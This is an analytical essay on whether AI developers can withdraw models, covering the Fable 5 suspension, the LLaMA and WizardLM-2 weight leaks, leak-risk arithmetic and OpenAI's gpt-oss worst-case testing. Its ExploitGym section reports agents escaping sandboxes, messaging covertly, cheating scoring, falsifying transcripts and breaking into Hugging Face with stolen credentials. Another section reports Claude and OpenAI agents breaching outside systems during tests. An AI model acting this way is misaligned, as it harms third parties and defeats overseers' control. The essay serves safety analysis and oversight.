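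Anthropic has since drafted a scale for judging jailbreaks that makes this comparison its first step. Each jailbreak gets a level from 0 to 4 based on four scores: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. If the first score is zero, the level is zero. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have rated as severe in December 2021 but would rate zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's technique would presumably also rate zero on Anthropic's account of the facts, so the scale is not a neutral way to judge that dispute.

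### What the repair cost

As a safety margin, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests it expected to be harmless, and the new classifier blocks more of them during routine coding and debugging. Mercor measured the effect on its own benchmarks in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. On software engineering tasks, the restored model succeeded 54.8% of the time, about 10 points less than in June. Almost all the loss came from debugging with data from running systems, where the success rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The rate fell only 2 points on tasks that involved connecting software systems and did not change on office work.

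Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same software benchmark. People who moved to it during the suspension therefore gave up about 20 points, and after 1 July they got back about half of that. (These are averages over benchmark tasks, and someone whose work never looks like security research may have noticed nothing.)

Debugging is also much of defenders' daily work, as Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers, meanwhile, could keep using foreign and open-weight models. She has long argued against broad export controls on security tools, but Mercor's figures support at least her point about debugging.

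Anthropic could keep adjusting the guardrails, so the disruption they caused was not permanent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. By then, customers of one company that routes requests between models were trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

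This ability to adjust supports the reversibility argument more strongly than the shutdown does. Anthropic could change the filter in front of Fable 5 for every user at once, then loosen it two months later, instead of having to either leave the model as it was or abandon it. It could not have changed or loosened the filter this way if it had published the weights.

### Whether the order made anyone safer

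Anthropic reran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Moussouris, who had no model to sell, also judged that other leading models would find the same bugs.

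Another of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and its weights are public. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026) dates their release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to 12 June, the day of the order. *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026), a listing by the hosting company Featherless, gives 11 June and also describes the weights as open. Anthropic writes only "Kimi K2.7", but Kimi K2.7-Code is presumably the model it tested. So when Fable 5 was withdrawn, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that, in Anthropic's tests, did everything in Amazon's report. The order applied only to Anthropic, and an order to Moonshot would have come too late to recall the weights.

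The government had a better argument than the report itself. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. If that is right, Fable 5's guardrails protected capabilities that no other model had, and a small flaw in them mattered mainly because it suggested that a larger one could follow. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. Axios's government source thought the company "overly confident" and said that a fix or a pause by Anthropic would have prevented the order.

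The worked example, with a benefit of 10 and damage of 150 per period, gives a rough idea of how sure officials needed to be. Suppose officials think a reported flaw is real with probability *q*. If they suspend the model while they check, users lose a benefit of 10 per period. If they leave it up, the expected damage is 150*q* per period. Suspension is better when 150*q* is more than 10, or when *q* is above 6.7%. The tolerable flaw probability for published weights is the same, because both calculations use the same benefit and damage.

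By that standard, a government could reasonably suspend a model on fairly weak evidence, since a mistaken suspension does little harm, and that harm ends when the model returns. But the 150 should include only damage that the suspension prevents. If attackers could do nine-tenths of it with other models, suspension would prevent only 15 per period, and *q* would have to be above 67% to justify it. If they could do all of it with other models, suspension would not be justified even if officials were certain.

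The evidence suggests that the last case applies to the technique Amazon reported, and the suspension probably prevented very little. Checking for a wider bypass that nobody had yet found may have justified 18 days offline, and CAISI's tests were the best available evidence on whether one existed. But the government could have run such tests before 9 June, and Anthropic says it had worked with the US government on testing the guardrails in the weeks before the release.

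The government's order may not have rested on technical evidence alone. The Trump administration and Anthropic had been fighting since early 2026 over military use of Claude. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid distrust over which foreign companies had access to Mythos. The ability to withdraw a model lets a provider correct its mistakes, but it also lets a government stop the model for reasons that have little to do with a flaw. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick, in the letter lifting the controls, reserved the right to impose them again.

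The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next models. At its request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, as Outlook Business reports, and released it more widely in July. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked having the government choose his customers. Holding back a hosted release this way avoids the broken integrations and sudden loss of access that Fable 5's users experienced.

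With open weights, a government has to restrict the users instead. Moussouris mentions in passing that the United States banned DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies later in 2026. Such a ban can stop officials from using the model, but it can't stop anyone else.

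## Harm done before a model could be stopped: the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

GPT-4o and Fable 5 were in public use when their developers withdrew them. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and only a few of its staff used it, for research. A developer has the most control over a model at this stage, before release, but OpenAI did not learn what the model had done until a week after the attack ended.

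### How a test became a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products, so that it could measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the damage was done by an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

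METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found a way to leave one another messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they worked together to cheat the scoring.

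OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After a server failed, staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the server and the tests resumed on 7 July, but by the next day agents were on the internet again.

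The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. They spent about two and a half days there, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Hugging Face's monitoring detected them, and the last action the company could reconstruct was on 13 July. According to METR, the attack was already winding down on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended.

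Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents responsible, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

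### What OpenAI could stop, and what remained

OpenAI began to stop ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the benchmark altogether the next day. By 23 July it had shut down work on that family of research models and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed.

The shutdown took ten days, although OpenAI held every copy of the model. Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline in less than five hours. OpenAI probably took longer because researchers may keep versions of an experimental model in many places, while customers reach a public service through a few gateways.

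The break-in at Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI acted. According to OpenAI's report, agents had run code on 41 of the site's production servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the benchmark.

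Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace theirs. It also analysed the attack logs with an open-weight model, because hosted models had refused the work. These steps restored the site's security, but they could not undo the fact that private code had been read. Anyone could also have downloaded the rows in the public dataset while they were there.

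The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or software that its users download. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services as a simulation. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had arranged for the agent to do this, so neither could have counted on it.

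OpenAI also had to repair its own systems. It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and rebuilt a cluster of computers with its database and storage. Stopping the research model would not have been enough, because earlier agents had left keys and code in storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

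Some effects may also have stayed in the research model. OpenAI notes that this model trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. When staff rebuilt the server in early July, they accidentally cleared that board, and by 8 July the model's agents had set up another.

### Two more incidents during tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model under test gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. These cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs searched (quoted in Willison, 2026), and the earliest dated from April.

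In one case Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer guardrails, published a harmful package on PyPI, a public index from which programmers install code. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the package ran on 15 systems. A published package resembles published weights in that removing it from the index prevents new downloads but does not help computers that have already run it. Anthropic lost control of the package even though it kept full control of the model.

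In the other incident, also involving OpenAI, one of the company's agents opened files on an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. The reporting delay also matters, because unless the portal's operators had already noticed the access, they could not begin to assess the exposure until OpenAI told them.

| Incident | Time until the developer discovered it | Time until the developer stopped it | What nobody could undo |
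|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days after the agents entered | 8 to 9 days for the test runs, 18 for the last version of the model | The reading and copying of private code and data |
| Harmful package | At most about four months | Not before the discovery in late July | The package's effects on 15 systems |
| Australian portal | About two months | Not before the discovery in August | The opening of the files |

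### What the model can reach

Under the reversibility argument, internal use is the safest release step and needs the least evidence, because it is the step where a developer can most easily end access. This reasoning works fairly well for a model that only writes text, because it mostly does harm through people who read its output. An agent that can run commands and reach a network changes other people's systems directly, and those changes remain after the developer switches it off.

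The worked example can include this. Until now, nearly all the damage ended when the provider withdrew the model. Let *L* be a loss that remains afterwards, such as stolen data. A flawed model that is in use for *k* periods is then worth −140*k* − *L*, and the tolerable flaw probability becomes

*p* = 100 / (100 + 140*k* + *L*).

If *L* is 1,260, the tolerable probability falls from 41.7% to 6.7% for a model withdrawn after one period, and from 6.7% to 3.6% for one withdrawn after ten. Stopping quickly still helps, but the promptly withdrawn model is now no safer a bet than published weights were in the original example. (An internal test brings information rather than sales, so the 100 doesn't carry over to OpenAI's case. The effect of *L* does.)

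The size of *L* depends on what the model can do and what it can reach, and a developer has to estimate both before the step. METR's findings suggest that this is difficult. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a developer that tested them one at a time would have underestimated the group. They managed this partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others information.

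Developers gather evidence before release to avoid harm later, but in this case gathering the evidence caused the harm. To learn how well a model could hack, OpenAI had to let it try with its usual safeguards off. An evidence requirement should therefore cover dangerous tests as well as the release decisions they inform.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company now requires monitoring of all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of the class of Astra, its next flagship, the requirement extends to every internal use with tools. Both requirements apply before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

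### Would containment have been enough?

OpenAI could have prevented the harm most directly with a better sandbox and someone watching the test, without understanding the research model any better beforehand. A sandbox the model cannot escape prevents harm no matter why the model tries to leave, and building one does not require interpreting the model's internal computations.

OpenAI gives some evidence for this view. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, it found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. These monitors are AI systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The agents' reasoning contained plenty of warning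 signs. For example, one agent described its use of a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would do on a different one. METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account. Monitoring had not failed entirely at the time. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have helped more in June than a better monitor.

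Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Many agents wrongly assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents wrote about this openly in their reasoning, which made it easier to discover. A model that left such plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch, and evidence from its internals would then be very useful. Anthropic's analyses of Claude Mythos Preview found internal signs of concealment in cases where its written reasoning did not mention any.

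For this incident, though, the most useful explanations came from studying training and behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Both findings point to remedies such as removing broken tasks and rewarding a model for stopping when it cannot finish.

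The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine, after such incidents, whether those remedies address the cause and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR is asking for understanding, much of which a developer could provide without reverse engineering the network.

Containment should still come first in a test like this one, because it limits the damage even when the developer has misjudged the model. But the agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox through previously unknown software flaws, and ExploitGym measures the ability to find such flaws. As models do better on the test, developers can rely less on the sandbox and need to know more about whether a model will try to escape.

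## Copies nobody could call back: LLaMA and WizardLM-2

OpenAI took ten days to shut down its research model after the Hugging Face break-in, but it could shut the model down completely because it held every copy. Meta could not do the same with its language model LLaMA in 2023, nor could Microsoft with WizardLM-2 in 2024, because they did not hold every copy. Someone got LLaMA's weights past an access restriction, and Microsoft's researchers put WizardLM-2's weights online before the company had approved their release.

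### Galactica, the demo that Meta could withdraw

Meta restricted access to LLaMA because of what had happened with Galactica, which it released in mid-November 2022. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) describes Galactica as six language models of different sizes for scientific work. Meta published the weights and a public demo. Galactica's answers sounded plausible but were often false, and some were offensive. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days and a public outcry. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, said the company wanted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it".

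Galactica's weights stayed up. The team wrote that day that it had paused the demo and that researchers could still have the models. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) took this to mean that researchers could request them, but anyone could still download the files. The change log of Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022), the page for the largest version, shows that on 18 November a staff member switched off the widget for trying the model in a browser. In July 2026 Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B* still offered the weights and listed 701 downloads in the previous month.

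Withdrawing the demo was a reasonable response to Galactica's particular flaw. The people most likely to believe a false scientific answer were casual visitors to a web page, and few of them would download a model with 120 billion parameters and find the hardware to run it. When the harm is that users are misled, a hosted demo can be more dangerous than downloadable weights, and withdrawing it removes most of the danger. But it doesn't stop people who want harmful output from running the weights themselves.

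### LLaMA gets out in a week

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, offered the model in four sizes under a non-commercial licence. Researchers had to fill in a form to get it, and Meta would approve applicants case by case from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was asked why the form was needed and, according to VentureBeat, blamed the abuse Meta had received over Galactica.

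Those applicants resemble the vetted testers in the table of release steps, whose access a developer can end. But Meta let this small group download the files, so nobody could take back their access.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so no central server holds it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta, on LLaMA's GitHub page, to add the torrent link. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy.

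Meta then tried to have the copies taken down. Within days, Hugging Face removed the ones it hosted. On 20 March an agent for Meta sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a copyright complaint about a repository with a script that downloaded the weights. The next day GitHub applied the complaint to the original repository and the copies other users had made of it, 403 in all. These repositories pointed to the weights but didn't contain them. The torrent had no owner Meta could write to, and a government with the legal power to order a recall would have the same problem.

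The leak did less visible harm than people feared. In a letter dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that it should have expected the model to spread. As evidence that LLaMA lacked restraint, they noted that it would write a message from a fake son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses they listed were minor, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use. LLaMA is therefore strong evidence of how fast weights spread but not of how much damage they do, and a more capable model could spread just as fast.

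The leak also undermined Meta's restrictions on access. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "still relatively closed to the public at large, but accessible to every malicious actor". People who respected the licence still had to apply, while others could use the leaked files without permission. The senators asked whether Meta had considered other ways to give researchers access, such as an API or a limited sandbox. Either could have kept the weights in Meta's hands, but some kinds of research need the weights themselves.

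### WizardLM-2 and the missing test

On 15 or 16 April 2024 (accounts differ), a Microsoft research group based in Beijing published WizardLM-2, made by fine-tuning a public model from the French company Mistral AI, and deleted it a few hours later. In a 16 April post reproduced by Android Authority, the group said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. It explained that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release procedure.

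Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, an extract from a report by The Information, describes a Deployment Safety Board that had to approve every model before publication and checked whether it would produce violent or disturbing content. But the researchers could evidently upload the files without the board's approval. A rule that people have to remember is a poor safeguard for a step that nobody can reverse. A developer could instead give the board the only credentials that allow an upload.

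404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face by the time Microsoft's group deleted it. The deletion also led to a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that the model must be toxic, according to *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post by the model-hosting company OctoAI.

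OctoAI was hosting a copy itself, and it had the testing company Vijil run a toxicity test of its own. Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories, such as insults and threats, and counted how often the model avoided a toxic answer. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and the Mistral model underneath it 89.46. The comparison with the base model is the right one for marginal risk, because anyone could already download the base model. WizardLM-2 did slightly worse in only one category, deliberate attacks, where it failed 2 of 50 prompts and the base model failed none. Both companies had something to sell, and Vijil's test may not match Microsoft's. (Their table also contains an error. It gives an older Mistral model 92.93, but the average of its nine category scores, which is how the other two totals come out, is 98.5.)

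So the researchers probably withdrew a model that was less toxic than the one it came from. If they had hosted the model, they could have paused access, run the test and switched it back on. Because they had published the weights, the pause affected only people who had not yet downloaded them. The researchers could not have recalled the existing copies even if the test had found something serious. On 15 February 2026, 22 months after the deletion, the benchmark site NC Bench (2026) logged a response from a model listed as microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b.

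### How hosted weights can leak

The reversibility argument depends on hosted weights staying where the provider put them. But the weights are files on computers that other people can reach, and they can get out in several ways.

An employee can copy a model's weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He took designs, not weights, but someone who can take one kind of confidential file out of a company may be able to take another.

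Outsiders can break in and steal weights. Few thefts from leading developers have become public, but this is only mildly reassuring. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice may prefer to say nothing. The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how exposed weights are. Agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own network, and the company, which can't guard copies it has forgotten, at first missed one version of its research model.

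A developer's partners can lose control of a model's weights. LLaMA's approved researchers were partners of this kind, though nobody has shown publicly which of them, if any, supplied the torrent. In a clearer case, Mistral AI confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. A developer that sells access through another company's data centres also relies on that company's security. Some safety policies also consider the possibility that a model could copy itself to other servers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists this among the capabilities that some developers test for.

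Finally, a rival can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Stanford researchers showed in March 2023 that this could be done cheaply. They trained the smallest LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's models, and the result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in their tests. They soon took down its demo because of false answers and rising costs.

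The method has since caused disputes between companies. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Still, a hosted model is exposed because customers can collect its answers even when its weights are locked up. A provider can only look for suspicious accounts and limit what each one gets.

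Unlike a leaked copy, a distilled model has different weights from the original, so it may be weaker and may or may not share a particular flaw. The distilled model's developer also trains it and decides how to release it. The arithmetic below therefore excludes distillation and covers only the routes by which the original weights escape.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose each route has a constant yearly rate of failure, written λ. The chance that this route has produced no leak after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them has produced a leak is the product of these terms:

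e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*) × e^(−λ₃*t*) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)*t*).

The rates simply add, and Commey uses the same result for attackers who have several ways to get a substitute for a withheld model. With invented rates for three routes:

| Route | Yearly rate | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Theft by outsiders | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Partner | 0.03 | 3.0% |
| All three | 0.10 | 9.5% |

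Over three years the combined chance is 26%. A developer that removed the insider risk completely would still face a 7.7% chance in the first year from the other two routes. It would gain most by reducing the largest rate, but it may not know which one is largest.

Each extra holder of the weights adds to the risk of a leak. If a developer sends the files to 200 research groups and each has a leak rate of only 0.01 per year, the combined rate is 2 per year, and the chance of a leak within a year is 86%. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, and both answers are needed to estimate the combined rate. Careful vetting lowers each group's rate, but a long list can easily undo the benefit.

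Commey warns that the formula rules out common shocks, events that open several routes at once. If one break-in would expose both the developer's servers and its partner's, adding the two routes' rates counts that break-in twice. The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful, because a model attracts more thieves when it is the best available than after others have caught up. The sum is a rough estimate, useful mainly because it stops a developer from judging its security by one route alone.

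Attackers might also get a comparable model without theft or a leak. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.95, or a 61% chance of getting one within a year. If that assumption is roughly right, securing the weights delays these attackers less than one would estimate from the leak rate alone. The delay is longer for people who have no other way to get such a model.

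### What a leak costs in the worked example

In the worked example, a flawed model that the provider withdraws after the first of ten periods is worth −140, a benefit of 10 less damage of 150. Now add a 10% chance that the weights leak during that first period. The provider withdraws the model as before, but the leaked copies go on causing a net loss of 140 in each of the nine remaining periods, or 1,260 in all. A flawed model is then worth

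−140 − 0.1 × 1,260 = −266,

and the expected value of release is 100(1 − *p*) − 266*p*, or 100 − 366*p*. The tolerable flaw probability falls from 41.7% to 27.3%. For a leak chance of *q*, the formula is

*p* = 100 / (240 + 1,260*q*).

| Chance of an early leak | Tolerable flaw probability | Worth of knowing beforehand, at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.7% | 7 |
| 1% | 39.6% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 27.3% | 13.3 |
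| 25% | 18.0% | 22.8 |
| 50% | 11.5% | 38.5 |
| 100% | 6.7% | 70 |

The last row is the case of published weights. Hosting with some chance of a leak falls between hosting with no chance of a leak and publishing the weights. A 10% chance of a leak removes about two-fifths of the difference in tolerable flaw probability between those two cases, and makes a perfect test before release worth almost twice as much as it would be with no chance of a leak.

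The loss of 140 is based on the assumption that as many people use the leaked copies as used the hosted model. That number is probably too high for a very large model, which few people have the hardware to run. But the people who go to the trouble may be those with the worst intentions, and the benefit of 10 shrinks if honest users avoid stolen copies. Meserole's remark about LLaMA supports this.

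The example also attributes the whole risk of a leak to the decision to release, although the weights of an unreleased model can also leak. Suppose the chance of a leak is 6% while the model is in internal use and 10% once the developer hosts it, because more servers then hold copies and more people know the model exists. Only the extra 4 points come from the release decision, so the tolerable probability is 34.4%. The other 6 points are a reason to test and protect the model before anyone outside the company uses it.

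A more serious problem is that a leaked model may lack its guardrails. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 run separately from the model, so a thief who took the weights would get the hacking abilities without the filter that blocks them. A model that is safe while its developer hosts it can therefore become dangerous once it leaks. Suppose a leaked copy causes the net loss of 140 a period even when the hosted model has no flaw. A 10% chance of a leak then means an average loss of 126, more than the 100 that the model is worth, so hosting it loses money at any flaw probability. Even if the hosted model were certain to have no flaw, the developer would have to keep the chance of a leak below 7.9% to avoid a loss. Tests of the hosted product cannot reveal this danger because they run with the filter on, so the developer has to test the model without it.

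### Security as a condition of a lower requirement

Developers already accept that weights need protection. METR compared twelve companies' published safety policies as of December 2025 and found that all but that of Naver, a South Korean company, covered weight security. As a model's dangerous capabilities grow, the policies require protecting its weights against more sophisticated attackers. OpenAI's framework requires security controls during the development of a model with "High" capabilities, and safeguards during the development of one with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This makes sense because the harm from a leak depends on what the model can do, and a leak can happen before release.

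RAND, an American research organisation, has provided the best-known scale for judging such protection. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* catalogues 38 ways to attack and defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers whom the protection would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
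| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND expected that reaching the highest level would take years and need help from governments. A developer's level shows which terms in the sum it has dealt with. A developer at SL3 should have low rates for employees and criminals, but the rate for state agencies may be almost as high as before. It can reasonably rely on withdrawal if it is worried about harm from criminals, but much less if a foreign state might use the model to cause the same harm.

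The formula also sets a limit on the chance of a leak. The limit falls as the chance of a serious flaw rises, so a developer that relies more on being able to withdraw a model needs better security. A developer that thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw can host the model if the chance of a leak is below 21%. At a 30% chance of a flaw the limit is 7%, and at 40% it is under 1%. Below a 6.7% chance of a flaw there is no limit, because the developer could publish the weights and still expect a net benefit.

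A rule that requires less evidence for hosting a model than for publishing its weights should therefore come with conditions on how the developer handles the weights. The developer should know where every copy is, including old versions and copies held by partners. It should state which attackers its security would stop, let an outside examiner check that claim, and have some way to detect that a copy has leaked. It should also test the model without its filters, since a thief could run it without them. If the developer can't meet these conditions and a leaked copy could do serious damage, there is little reason to require less evidence for hosting, and the developer should want nearly as much as it would before publishing the weights.

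## Testing the worst case before release: gpt-oss, August 2025

Published weights, like stolen ones, come without the filters around a hosted model. Anyone can legally download them and train the model further for as long as they like. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train them to stop refusing harmful requests or to be better at causing harm.

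OpenAI therefore carried out the attack itself before the release. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and measured how dangerous it became. They kept these versions private.

### Why refusals are a poor test

Developers of open models have usually reported how often a model refuses unsafe requests. gpt-oss-120b did well by that measure. When testers combined harmful requests with a known jailbreak, it avoided an unsafe answer in 97.9% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the type of request. o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, did about as well.

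In OpenAI's worst-case study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such tests examine the version the developer releases, while an attacker will use a modified one. With one more stage of training, the researchers brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. Knowing that the refusal rate is high helps a company that wants to build a chatbot on gpt-oss, but it is very weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

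The developer has to test what others could feasibly turn the model into. Nobody can try every modification, so the developer must decide which attacker it is worried about and then modify the model as well as that attacker could. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

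That last assumption depends less on money than it may seem. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This is also a seven-figure sum, though it leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which may well cost more. The imagined attacker differs from a real developer mostly in know-how.

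### What OpenAI trained and tested

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers left self-improvement out of the worst-case testing because gpt-oss was far below High there and they did not expect a little more training to change that.

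Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, on the internal system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. In one stage they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They published only an outline of the procedure, to avoid instructing attackers.

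They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to simulate an attacker who gets past its guardrails.

| Test | Expert score for comparison | gpt-oss after the added training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
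| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without help | None | 0%, the same as o3 |

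The added training made a large difference in biology. The released model scored 0 on the long written answers because it refused to give any, but after training it passed the expert baseline. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. The model still fell short at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after the researchers trained it specifically for that.

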